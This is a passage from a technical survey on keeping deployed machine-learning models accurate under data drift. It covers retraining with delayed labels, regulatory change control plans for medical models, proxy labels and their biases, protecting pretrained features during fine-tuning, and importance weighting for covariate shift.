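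The fixed total budget explains part of these failures. A bank that could retrain once more after a real change would be harmed less by a few earlier false alarms. But false alarms can be very common when the outcome is rare. On a set of card payments that Dasari tested and then excluded, the drift trigger used its whole budget before the change in 51 of 54 trial configurations. A drift test on the inputs alone can also mislead. In the same payments, 190 of 428 features had shifted, with no consistent loss of accuracy.

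Slow deployment can also reduce the number of retrainings. When retrainings were scheduled every 500 steps but each model took 520 steps to train and deploy, every second one was skipped, so a budget of 20 retrainings produced only about 10 new models.

Dasari's model was a linear classifier, and more complex models may respond differently to single-case updates. A more serious limit is that every label arrived immediately after the prediction. If outcomes take 30 days, both incremental updates and error-triggered retraining rely on cases at least 30 days old. The finding that the retraining policy hardly matters is therefore a poor guide for lending or fraud detection.

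### Experiments with delayed labels

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) withheld each label until 800 more cases had arrived. They used eight real data streams and made five more by adding drift or faulty inputs to real ones. The model was a decision tree designed for streams.

Retraining every 2,700 cases still helped on most streams, but the gains varied widely. Compared with never retraining, it raised accuracy from roughly 17% to 54% on a stream of insect-sensor readings with recurring changes, from about 54% to 60% for flight delays, and from 72% to 73% for electricity prices. On a stream of poker hands with hardly any drift, 379 retrainings did not improve accuracy.

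Sadeghian and colleagues also built a more cautious system. It retrains only if a detector has signalled drift, the current model has lost enough accuracy, and at least 70% of the first 2,700 cases from the estimated change onward have labels. Otherwise, it alerts a human and leaves the model unchanged. A new model first handles a fifth of the incoming cases, then all of them, and the system returns to the old model if the new one does worse.

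These precautions delay full adaptation until about 6,390 cases after a change. Labels arrive 800 cases late, and the system needs 1,890 labelled cases from after the change, so it cannot retrain until about 2,690 cases have passed. The first stage of the trial needs 300 labelled cases from a fifth of the traffic, which takes 1,500 cases plus the 800-case label delay. The second stage takes 600 cases plus the same delay. On a weather stream where the added drift reversed every 2,253 cases, the system did worse in 25 of 30 runs than a model that was never retrained.

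When one retraining was weighted no more heavily than one wrong prediction, scheduled or drift-triggered retraining had the best score, or tied for it, on all 13 streams. The cautious system clearly beat all three alternatives (scheduled retraining, drift-triggered retraining and no retraining) at the same weighting on only four streams, and only when a retraining counted as at least 41 to 237 errors, depending on the stream. When a retraining counted as more than about 1,000 to 2,000 errors, never retraining was best.

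There is only weak evidence that the trial of new models protects against training on faulty data. In 22 of 30 runs on flight data with subtle faults in the inputs, the system withdrew poorly performing models after the faults began. It still made about 26,000 fewer correct predictions, out of some 539,000, than plain drift-triggered retraining, partly because it trained on fewer cases. Adding the trial to drift-triggered retraining reduced the largest temporary drop in accuracy, which a trial ought to limit, on only 6 of 13 streams. A hospital may still want a trial, because these scores count every error equally and so don't reflect how much harm a bad medical model can do.

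Removing the label delay did not always help the cautious system either. It raised the score on one group of streams but lowered it on the insect data. The effect of a delay therefore depends on the data as well as the delay's length, and a team can measure it by replaying its own past records with the labels delayed.

A second study with delayed labels offers much less evidence. V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a policy to decide when to update a model that predicts flight delays. The policy updated the model in 1.6% of periods, against 9.9% for a fixed schedule, and gave a higher F1 score (0.21 against 0.17). Delaying the labels by up to ten batches of 200 flights did not reduce that score. But the model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on delayed and on punctual flights, was about 51% under either policy. Guessing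 would give 50%, so the model had almost no skill for stale data to reduce.

### Paying for faster labels

Sometimes a team can shorten the delay for a few cases, for example by asking investigators to examine some of yesterday's payments straight away. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to compute an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, the model stays in service, perhaps with small corrections. Otherwise, the system stops relying on the model's predictions, hands cases to humans, and may return to an earlier model or retrain.

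The sample has to be random, since investigators who pick the most suspicious payments will find a different error rate. It also has to be fairly large. With 12 errors in 100 sampled cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of about 24% for a single check. With 1,000 cases and the same observed error rate, the limit is about 16%. Limits that stay valid over repeated checks are higher.

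Checking a model's current accuracy takes far fewer labels than training a new model, so it is a sensible use of a small labelling budget. It does not help with loan defaults or one-year survival, because nobody can look up an outcome that has not happened yet.

### Rules on updating medical models

For medical software, the law can delay deployment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a device at a single point in time, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that later changes generally require a further submission. If a six-month review replaced the one-week validation in the earlier calculation, the average age of the training data would rise from 97 days to 270.

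In 2022, Congress gave manufacturers a way around this by letting them submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission, provided that the device remains safe and effective. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). It is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that meets the law.

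An earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the method into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, which correspond closely to the steps of the retraining loop. A manufacturer that wants to retrain every month therefore has to settle its data, tests and release procedure before it knows how the data will change. This suits slow, expected drift much better than a sudden break, which may require a change the plan doesn't cover.

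Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified. The idea is nevertheless spreading beyond the United States. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt these plans.

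### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

Labels that arrive on time can still mislead if the team sees outcomes only for the cases it approved, as in lending. Dasari's loan data contain only loans that reached a final outcome, so the accuracy figures don't cover applicants the lender refused.

If the lender used only the model's own inputs to decide, its decisions don't change the risk for each kind of applicant, just as with referrals based only on the test reading. Retraining then works for every kind of applicant the lender sometimes approves, but the labels provide no information about the kinds it always refuses.

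The error is larger when the people making decisions use information the model lacks. Suppose 30% of applicants with a low credit score would default. Loan officers interview them all and approve the more reliable half, of whom 15% default. Of the rejected half, 45% would have defaulted. A model trained on the approved loans, with only the score as input, predicts a 15% risk for low-scoring applicants. If the bank then drops the interviews and lends to everyone with a predicted risk below 20%, it will approve all low-scoring applicants, and 30% of them will default. Validation on past loans would not have revealed this, because those loans went only to people the officers approved.

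The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the bank would normally refuse. The bank loses money on some of these loans, but it gets outcomes that no amount of data from approved customers can replace. Fraud teams can do the same more cheaply by investigating a random sample of the payments their model classifies as safe.

### Outcomes changed by the prediction

Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict, which researchers call *performative prediction*. For example, when a correct warning leads to successful treatment, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records, and retraining on those records teaches the model to stop giving it.

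Suppose half of the patients with a high reading will deteriorate if untreated, but only 10% will if treated early. The clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model, trained on untreated patients, predicts a 50% risk for patients with a high reading, so the clinic treats them all and 10% deteriorate. A second model, trained on these treated patients, predicts 10%, so the clinic stops treating patients with a high reading and half of them deteriorate. A third model, trained on these untreated patients, predicts 50% again.

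Each model in this cycle is accurate on its training data. The second model would pass validation on any patients from the same months, because they all had the treatment. A longer training window reduces the swings by mixing treated and untreated patients, but it does not separate the risk with treatment from the risk without it.

The swings can stop if doctors respond more gradually. Suppose the share of patients they treat equals the predicted risk. A prediction p then leads to an actual risk of 0.5 − 0.4p. Starting from 50%, successive models predict 30%, 38%, 35% and 36%, and the predictions settle at about 36%. The predictions now match the outcomes they help to produce, and the model's accuracy looks stable. But 36% is neither the risk without treatment (50%) nor the risk with it (10%), and doctors need to know both to decide whether to treat.

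To estimate these two risks, the team has to log the treatment alongside the prediction and the outcome. It can then fit separate models for treated and untreated patients, or include treatment as an input. Both approaches work only if some patients were treated and similar patients were not, for reasons that the records capture. A company that sends discounts to customers likely to leave can withhold the discount from a random 5% to measure how many leave without it. A clinic usually cannot withhold a treatment that it believes in. If it treats every patient with a high reading, its only evidence about the untreated risk comes from increasingly old records of patients it saw before the model went into use.

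## Fine-tuning on proxy data

A team that cannot wait for the true outcomes may be able to fine-tune its model on a proxy, a substitute outcome that is available now. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model and usually needs far fewer labelled cases than training from scratch. The result depends on how well the proxy matches the true outcome, and training does not reveal a mismatch.

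### Four kinds of proxy

One kind of proxy is the true outcome in a similar population, such as labelled cases from a nearby hospital. For these to be useful, patients with the same inputs must have the same risk in both places (covariate shift), and the hospital's cases must include every kind of patient the clinic now sees (support overlap). The hospital should also have gone through the same change. If the clinic's problem is a new analyser, a hospital that installed the same machine a year ago may be a better source than one with more similar patients and the old machine.

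A team can also use an earlier or easier outcome in the target population. For example, a lender can predict missed payments in the first three months as a substitute for defaults. Suppose 40% of past borrowers who missed an early payment went on to default, and 2% of the others did. If p is an applicant's predicted chance of missing an early payment, the risk of default is

0.40 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p)

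An applicant with p = 30% therefore has a 13.4% risk of default. The formula assumes that once the lender knows whether an applicant missed a payment, the applicant's other details don't help predict default. That is false if students often forget a payment but nearly always repay. The formula also assumes that the 40% and 2% still hold. If the lender stops offering automatic payments, more people will miss a payment by accident, and fewer than 40% of those who miss one will default.

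Online shops often use clicks as a substitute for purchases. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) found that a high price on the travel site Expedia discouraged bookings far more than it discouraged clicks. A system trained on clicks would therefore recommend expensive hotels that people look at but don't book.

Labels can also come from another model or from written rules, such as a rule that counts a patient as septic if a doctor ordered certain antibiotics. A model trained on these labels learns their systematic errors, so the errors need to be rare and should not follow a pattern in the inputs.

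Finally, whole examples can be synthetic. *Two Losses Are Better Than One* (Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach, 2023) mentions simulators that avoid damaging a real robot and artificial records that replace sensitive personal data. Realistic synthetic inputs can still be useless if their relation to the outcome is wrong for the target setting. A generator trained on the clinic's old records reproduces the old relation, so it cannot correct for concept drift.

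A simulation that includes the change can help. In the earlier example of concept drift, the new analyser reads high for 42.5% of healthy people instead of 20%. If engineers know this figure, the team can change 180 of the 640 low readings from healthy patients to high in its source data of 1,000 patients. The altered data then contain 160 ill and 340 healthy patients with high readings, so a model trained on them learns the correct risk of 32% for patients with high readings.

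### Accuracy on the proxy and accuracy on the truth

Suppose a fine-tuned model matches the proxy label in 92% of new cases, and the proxy label is wrong in 5% of those new cases. The model's accuracy on the true outcome can differ from its accuracy on the proxy by at most the share of cases where the proxy is wrong, because every other case counts the same in both. The true accuracy is therefore between 87% and 97%.

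Of 1,000 labels, 50 are wrong, and the model matches 920 of them all. The model is correct on 870 cases if its matches include all 50 wrong labels, and on 970 if they include none.

Random mistakes in the labels do little harm, given enough data, because no model can learn to predict them from the inputs. If 95% of the labels are correct, a model with true accuracy a matches 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) of all the labels, so a 92% match means a true accuracy of about 97%. But if the mistakes follow a pattern in the inputs, fine-tuning teaches the model that pattern, and its true accuracy moves towards 87% while its score against the proxy labels is still 92%.

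Label errors concentrated in one group do much more harm to that group than the model's average accuracy shows. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a minority and all 50 wrong labels are theirs. The model matches 92% of the labels in this group, as it does elsewhere. It differs from the labels for 8 patients, and the labels differ from the truth for 50, so the model is wrong about between 42 and 58 of the 100 patients, which is about as accurate as tossing a coin. Its accuracy over all 1,000 patients is still 87% to 89%.

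To use the bound, a team needs the 5% error rate, and measuring that rate requires cases with both outcomes. If those cases are old, the rate may have changed with the data.

### Health costs as a proxy for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found serious errors concentrated among Black patients in software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The software predicts patients' health costs and uses the predictions as a measure of medical need. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients.

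Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. On average, the Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses (1.9 against 1.2) but only 12% higher annual costs ($8,442 against $7,540). The hospital automatically selected patients for its care programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

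To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated a fairer rule that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing the software on its own target would not have revealed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that such software predicted costs equally well for both groups. The bias appeared only in a comparison with another measure of illness.

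The number of recorded illnesses is also an imperfect measure. Bastani notes that a medical record shows a diagnosis only if the patient visited the provider, so the count probably misses more illness among people with poor access to care. The true gap may therefore be larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

A small sample can help a team choose a better proxy before it trains anything. The same study of health-care biases tests a method called AEquity, which compares total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible outcomes. The study finds that a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients, is enough to identify the least biased outcome.

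The choice of inputs also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this using the health-cost case. Adding an input can improve predictions of a biased label while worsening predictions of the true outcome. For example, people who live far from a hospital may use less care. Adding distance to the model would then improve its cost predictions, but it would also lower the scores of distant patients who are as ill as patients who live nearby.

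### Labels from language models

A language model can label thousands of medical records cheaply, but the value of the labels depends on the source text. If the source is a summary written at the end of a hospital stay, the model extracts an outcome that a doctor has already recorded. Bastani notes that people can get more reliable outcomes by reviewing doctors' and nurses' notes, but that this is too expensive on a large scale. Using a language model removes much of that expense.

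If the language model receives only the temperature and blood results that the clinic's own model uses, its label is just another prediction. It would give each patient the same label in both of the worlds with opposite outcomes. Its prediction may still be better than the old model's, because it was trained on medical information from many other sources. But it has no information about a recent change at the clinic unless somebody supplies it.

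Even labels extracted from notes contain errors. Suppose the language model finds 90% of sepsis cases and wrongly reports sepsis in 2% of other patients, whatever their inputs. If the true risk is r, the share with a positive label is

0.90r + 0.02(1 − r)

A model trained on these labels predicts 46% for patients whose true risk is 50%. It still ranks patients correctly, and the team can reverse the formula to recover the true risks. But in practice the error rates probably depend on the inputs. For example, notes on short stays may be brief, and the language model would miss more cases among those patients.

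A doctor can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of records. With 10 errors in 200 records, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. A group that makes up a tenth of patients contributes only about 20 of those records, so the doctor should check extra records from small groups.

### How to fine-tune

In a neural network, the early layers turn an input into *features*, which are numbers that summarise it, and the last layer turns the features into a prediction. *Pretraining* on a large general dataset gives the early layers useful features before anyone trains the model for a particular task. A careful fine-tuning procedure then looks like this:

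1. Set aside some proxy cases for validation, and save any true outcomes from the target setting for a final test.
2. Keep the last layer if the new labels record the same outcome as before. Otherwise, replace it.
3. Train only the last layer, leaving the others fixed.
4. Train all the layers together, trying several low learning rates. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights.)
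5. Stop each run when accuracy on the validation cases stops improving, and keep the best run.
6. Compare the result with the old model on the true outcomes, if there are any.

With a very small dataset, it can be better to stop after the third step. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work where training every layer did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. The test cases in that comparison came from the same distribution as the training cases.

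When all the labels are proxies, the validation step selects the learning rate and stopping point that are best for predicting the proxy, but a model can keep getting better at predicting clicks while getting worse at predicting purchases. If the team has enough true outcomes, it should use some for validation and keep the rest for the final test.

The team can also mix source cases into the training data so that the model stays accurate under conditions that the proxy data lack. Like keeping older cases when retraining, this slows learning if P(y|x) has changed.

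### Damage to pretrained features

Training all layers can make predictions worse for kinds of input missing from the fine-tuning data. Suppose two blood markers, A and B, raise a risk score equally. Pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, A + B, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 1. But in the fine-tuning data, A varies while B is always 0.

If the last layer starts with a weight of 0 and all layers train together in very small steps, both that weight and the coefficient of A inside the feature rise. Training ends when their product reaches 1, with a weight of 0.79 and a coefficient of 1.27. The coefficient of B stays at 1 because no patient in the data had any B. The model now predicts perfectly for patients like those in the data, but it counts each unit of B as 0.79 instead of 1.

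Training only the last layer avoids this, since its weight rises to 1 and the model is right about both markers. Training all the layers afterward changes nothing, because no error is left to correct. Real features are imperfect, so the extra training can improve them, and it distorts them less when the last layer is already good.

Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for linear networks and tested it on ten image-recognition problems whose test images differed from the fine-tuning images.

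| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | All layers | Last layer only | Last layer, then all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos | New photos collected in a similar way | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Sketches | Photos, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of all ten problems | Different images | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
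| Average of the fine-tuning datasets | New images of the same kind | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used labels from the test setting to choose the learning rate and stopping point, training all layers reached an average accuracy of only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the last layer alone. The damage also depended on the pretrained network having good features. With a weaker pretrained network, training all layers reached 71% on an animal-recognition problem, compared with 66% for training the last layer alone.

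Another remedy is to average the weights of the old and fine-tuned models:

new weights = (1 − a) × old weights + a × fine-tuned weights

Kumar and colleagues cite Wortsman and colleagues (2021), who found that such averaging reduced the trade-off between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. The old model must already perform the task, so averaging works for updating a sepsis model but not for giving it a new outcome to predict. The value of a is also hard to choose without target labels. Validation on the proxy data will tend to favour the fine-tuned model, even if a value nearer the middle would be better for the target setting.

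These experiments used image networks from 2020 and 2021. Kumar and colleagues expected the problem to matter more as pretraining improved, because fine-tuning can do more damage when the original features are better. For a deployed model, the risk is greatest when the team replaces the last layer and the proxy data cover only some of the target inputs. The risk is much lower if the model already predicts the right outcome and the proxy cases resemble all of the clinic's patients.

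### Correcting a proxy with a few true labels

Good training cannot remove an error that is in the labels themselves, but a few true outcomes may be enough to correct it. Bastani's method does this for linear models with d inputs. It assumes that

β_true = β_proxy + δ

where each β lists the coefficients for one outcome or population, and the difference δ is zero for all but s of the inputs. On Expedia, for example, the coefficients for bookings and clicks were similar except for price. The method has two stages:

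1. Estimate β_proxy by ordinary least squares on the proxy data.
2. On the cases with true labels, choose the coefficients β that minimise the mean squared error plus λ × Σ|β_j − β̂_proxy,j|, where β̂_proxy is the estimate from the first stage.

The penalty in the second stage keeps each coefficient at its proxy value unless the true labels provide good evidence for moving it. A larger λ requires stronger evidence. The two stages don't have to share data, so a large hospital can send its coefficients to a small one without sending any patient records.

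The table gives the total error in the coefficients, leaving out constants and logarithms, for n true labels with noise σ and m proxy labels with noise τ.

| Method | Total error |
|---|---|
| True labels only | at least dσ/√n |
| Proxy labels only | at least Σ\|δ_j\| + dτ/√m |
| Averaging the two models, or training on a weighted mix | at least the smaller of the two above |
| Two stages | at most the larger of sσ/√n and sdτ/√m |

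If 3 of 100 inputs have different coefficients, using true labels alone takes about (100/3)² ≈ 1,100 times as many true labels to reach the same error as this method. This estimate ignores constants and logarithms, which could greatly reduce the advantage. The method also needs plenty of proxy data, and the true-labelled cases must vary in the inputs whose coefficients differ. For example, no method can learn how price affects bookings from a true-labelled sample in which every hotel costs the same.

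Bastani tested this on simulated data with 100 inputs, 1,000 proxy labels and 150 true labels. When δ had few non-zero entries, the two-stage method predicted almost as well as a model given the exact difference. When every coefficient differed, it predicted only slightly better than a model trained on a weighted mix.

On samples of 10,000 Expedia search results, the method closed half the gap between the weighted mix and a model trained on the full dataset of over 2.2 million results. It identified price as a source of bias in about 70 of 100 trials.

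A test on diabetes used 980 patients from larger providers as proxies for 301 patients at a medium-sized one. The method again predicted best, and the differences it found between the groups were largely in record-keeping. Diabetes was about equally common in both groups, but 4.6% of the proxy patients had a recorded diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, compared with 0.6% of the target provider's patients. A physician suggested that doctors at the target provider were less willing to ask patients to fast for the test. Obesity was diagnosed in 5.6% of the proxy patients and 0.9% of the target patients, although their recorded body-mass indices were similar.

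With no true labels, the second stage has no data and returns the proxy coefficients. Using them means assuming that δ = 0, which for hotels means that price affects bookings exactly as it affects clicks. Every other value of δ fits the proxy data and the unlabelled target inputs equally well, so more of either cannot help estimate δ.

Labels that arrive late can sometimes be used to estimate δ. A lender that waits a year to learn which loans default has records of both early missed payments and defaults for its older loans. It can estimate δ from those loans and add it to a model of missed payments on recent loans. This assumes that δ has stayed the same, which may be more plausible than assuming that the whole relation between applicants' characteristics and default has stayed the same.

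A simulator may differ from reality in too many ways for a short list of corrections to fix. Woodworth and colleagues propose using true cases to correct the direction of training. At each step, their method replaces the slope of the simulated error with the slope of the true error, measured on one or a few true cases, and uses the simulation for everything else. It also limits how far the model can move in one step.

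For example, suppose the simulated error is (w − 3)² and the true error is (w − 5)². Training on the simulation alone ends at w = 3. At that point the simulated slope is 0 but the true slope is −4, so the corrected problem is to minimise (w − 3)² − 4(w − 3), which gives w = 5, the true optimum. The method requires the two error curves to bend in similar ways, but their lowest points can be far apart. With few true cases the measured slope is noisy, so in practice, training takes many small steps.

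### Proxies for a hidden cause

When the shift comes from something nobody measured, a proxy can serve as an extra observation about each patient rather than a replacement for the outcome. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) explain that if a hidden factor affects both the inputs and the outcome, a change in how common it is can alter P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y) all at once, so neither the covariate shift nor the label shift assumption holds.

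Suppose the hidden factor is weakened immunity. Among patients with a high reading, the risk of illness is 70% for those with weakened immunity and 20% for the rest. On a questionnaire, 60% of patients with weakened immunity report recent infections, compared with 10% of the others. Two hospitals have data on both outcomes and questionnaire answers, while the new clinic has only questionnaire answers.

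| Patients with a high reading | Weakened immunity (not observed) | Answer yes | Risk of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Hospital B | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| New clinic | 80% | 50% | 60% (not yet known) |

At both hospitals, the risk is 10 percentage points higher than the share of patients who answer yes. This rule gives the correct risk at the clinic, 50% + 10% = 60%, although nobody there has measured immunity or seen an outcome.

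Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, generalise this calculation. Their method learns a *bridge function* h(w, x) from the source data, where w is the proxy, such that

expected outcome given x = Σ_w h(w, x) P(w|x)

in every source population. It then applies the same function to the target's own P(w|x). In the example, h is 1.1 for a yes and 0.1 for a no. These values are not probabilities, but their average over the clinic's patients is the correct risk of 0.6.

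This assumes that answers to the questionnaire depend only on immunity, and in the same way everywhere. Every level of immunity at the clinic must also occur in the source data. There must be at least as many source populations, and at least as many possible answers, as levels of immunity, and the populations must differ enough. If immunity varies continuously, no finite number of source populations guarantees a correct result.

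A second version works with a single source population. It requires a *concept*, an intermediate variable that carries the direct effect of the input on the outcome. The team must observe both the concept and the proxy in the target setting, but it doesn't need to observe the outcome there.

In simulations with three source populations, Tsai and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Their method scored 0.88 on one task, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on all the source data together and 0.94 for a model trained with target labels. On another task, the gain was much smaller (0.86 against 0.85).

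The results on real chest X-rays were mixed. Tsai and colleagues resampled the data to change how often men and women had normal scans, and used patients' ages as the proxy. The version for several source populations was tested with only two, and it did no better than comparable models trained on the source data alone. The concept version recovered much of the accuracy of a model trained on target labels. But its concept was a numerical summary of the radiologist's report, and the outcome was whether the same report mentioned a finding. A hospital with those reports could read the outcomes from them, so this experiment is weak evidence that the method helps when outcomes are missing.

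A simpler approach is to add the proxy to the model as an ordinary input. Reddy and colleagues find that inputs carrying information about a hidden factor improve predictions in new settings, even if they do not cause the outcome. In the example, a model trained at Hospital A on the reading alone predicts a 30% risk for the clinic's patients with high readings. Adding the questionnaire as an input raises the average prediction for these patients to 37.5%, still far below the true 60%.

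All these uses fail if the link between the proxy and the hidden factor changes. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) warns that new measurement or reporting practices can weaken this link, and that using the proxy can then make predictions worse. Suppose nurses at another clinic prompt patients for details, which raises the share of yes answers by 10 points at each level of immunity. If its patients are otherwise like those at Hospital A, 30% answer yes and the rule predicts a risk of 40%, although the true risk is still 30%.

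A proxy may also be too crude to separate all levels of the hidden factor. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) group together the levels that produce the same distribution of answers. They prove that the data can still determine the right predictor if the source populations mix these groups in sufficiently different proportions and the groups capture the differences that matter for the outcome. They cannot test the second condition directly. If the questionnaire cannot separate moderate from severe immune weakness, and the clinic has more of the severe cases than the hospitals did, the extra risk will not show in the answers. Their method had lower errors than earlier ones, but only on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

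### Continued pretraining on unlabelled text

A team with no usable proxy can continue pretraining on unlabelled text from the target setting, such as the clinic's recent notes. This trains the model to predict hidden words or the next word in that text. The team then fine-tunes the model on the labelled source data. Continued pretraining can help if the new notes use unfamiliar words or a different layout. The WILDS 2.0 experiments, which belong under feature alignment, measured its effect on real shifts.

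Training on unlabeled text from the new setting helps less than fine-tuning on a good proxy because the text has no outcome labels. The model can learn from the new notes that an unfamiliar abbreviation means fever, but it will still use the link between fever and sepsis that it learned from the old patients, unless the new notes describe how that link has changed.

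## Reweighting labelled data to match the new setting

A team with no proxy labels can still adapt a model using its source data and some unlabelled target inputs. *Importance weighting* makes each source case count more if similar cases are more common in the target setting, and less if they are rarer. The team then trains or tests the model on the weighted data. Similar cases are those with the same input if the team assumes covariate shift, or the same outcome if it assumes label shift.

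### Weights for covariate shift

Let ℓ(h(x), y) be the loss when the model predicts h(x) and the outcome is y, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The target risk is the average loss over target cases:

target risk = Σ P_target(x) P(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

The sum runs over every combination of x and y. Covariate shift means that P(y|x) is the same in both settings. Multiplying and dividing by P_source(x) therefore gives

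target risk = Σ P_source(x) P(y|x) w(x) ℓ(h(x), y), where w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

This is an average over *source* cases, with each loss multiplied by w(x), so labelled source data are enough to estimate it. The division requires support overlap, because w(x) is undefined for an input that never occurs in the source data.

High readings rose from 32% in the source data to 50% at the clinic, and low readings fell from 68% to 50%. The weights are 0.50/0.32 = 1.56 for a high reading and 0.50/0.68 = 0.74 for a low one. The rule "ill if high" is wrong about the 16% of source patients who are healthy with a high reading and the 4% who are ill with a low one. Its weighted error is 1.56 × 16% + 0.74 × 4% = 28%, which is its true error at the clinic under covariate shift.

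### Estimating the weights

With only two possible readings, the team can get the weights by counting. With many features, hardly any input occurs twice, so the team has to estimate w(x) with a model. One common method trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If p(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the target setting, then

w(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x)) × (number of source inputs) / (number of target inputs)

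Suppose the team has 1,000 source readings, 320 of them high, and 200 target readings, 100 of them high. The classifier learns that 100 of the 420 high readings are from the clinic, so the odds that a high reading is from the clinic are 100/320 = 0.31. Multiplying by 1,000/200 gives 1.56 again.

The classifier needs accurate probabilities, especially near 1. Raising p(x) from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the weight.

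*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists two other approaches that also avoid estimating the two distributions separately. *Kernel mean matching* chooses weights so that many functions of the input have the same average in the weighted source data as in the target data. *KLIEP*, from Sugiyama and colleagues, represents w(x) as a sum of smooth bumps. It sets their heights to maximise the average of log w(x) over the target inputs, while keeping the average weight over the source inputs at 1. For the clinic's two readings, both methods give the same weights as counting.

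### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make estimates noisier, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate them. A common rule of thumb measures this with the *effective sample size*:

(Σw)² / Σw²

For 1,000 source patients with the clinic's weights, the effective sample size is 870, so a weighted average over all 1,000 is roughly as noisy as an unweighted average over 870.

The loss is much greater when the two settings overlap less. If a model uses d independent blood values, each with a bell-curve distribution whose average is half a standard deviation higher in the target setting, the effective share of the source data is about e^(−d/4).

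| Blood values that shifted | Effective share | Effective cases out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 7,800 |
| 5 | 29% | 2,900 |
| 10 | 8% | 820 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 67 |
| 40 | 0.005% | Fewer than 1 |

None of these shifts is large by itself, but few source patients resemble the target patients in all 40 values at once.

The effective sample size computed from real data can be too high. It is never below 1, and it misses source cases that would have had very large weights but aren't in the sample. So the team should also look for target inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to the target setting. Weighting can't provide outcomes for patients unlike anyone in the source data. In this example the weights also have no upper limit, which violates an assumption of many theorems about weighting. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation (2026)*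 develops an estimator for such cases.

### Reducing the noise

One remedy is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. For the clinic, a power of ½ changes the weights to 1.25 and 0.86 and raises the effective sample size from 87% to 97%. But high readings then make up only 41% of the weighted data, compared with 50% at the clinic. Teams usually choose the power by weighted validation or a related criterion. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging (2026)* points out that using one power ignores the uncertainty in that choice, and combines models instead.

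Another remedy is to leave irrelevant features out of the weights. If the clinic's patients are taller than the source patients, weights based on all features will vary with height, even if height has nothing to do with the illness. Jiao and colleagues calculate how much irrelevant features increase error in a simplified problem, where the model only has to estimate how common an outcome is. Suppose the values of an irrelevant feature are spread evenly in the source data, but in the target setting values near the top of the range are 1.9 times as common and values near the bottom a tenth as common. Weighting by that feature multiplies the extra error from limited data by 1.27, and weighting by ten such features multiplies it by about 11.

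Their method first trains a network to compress the inputs into a few features that predict the outcome, then computes weights from those features alone. Compared with unweighted training on the same kind of compressed features, weights computed from the original inputs raised accuracy on three of six datasets, made no difference on two, and lowered it from 84.8% to 81.6% on an artificial one. Weights computed from the compressed features gave higher accuracy than either alternative on all six datasets, reaching 91.1% on the artificial one.

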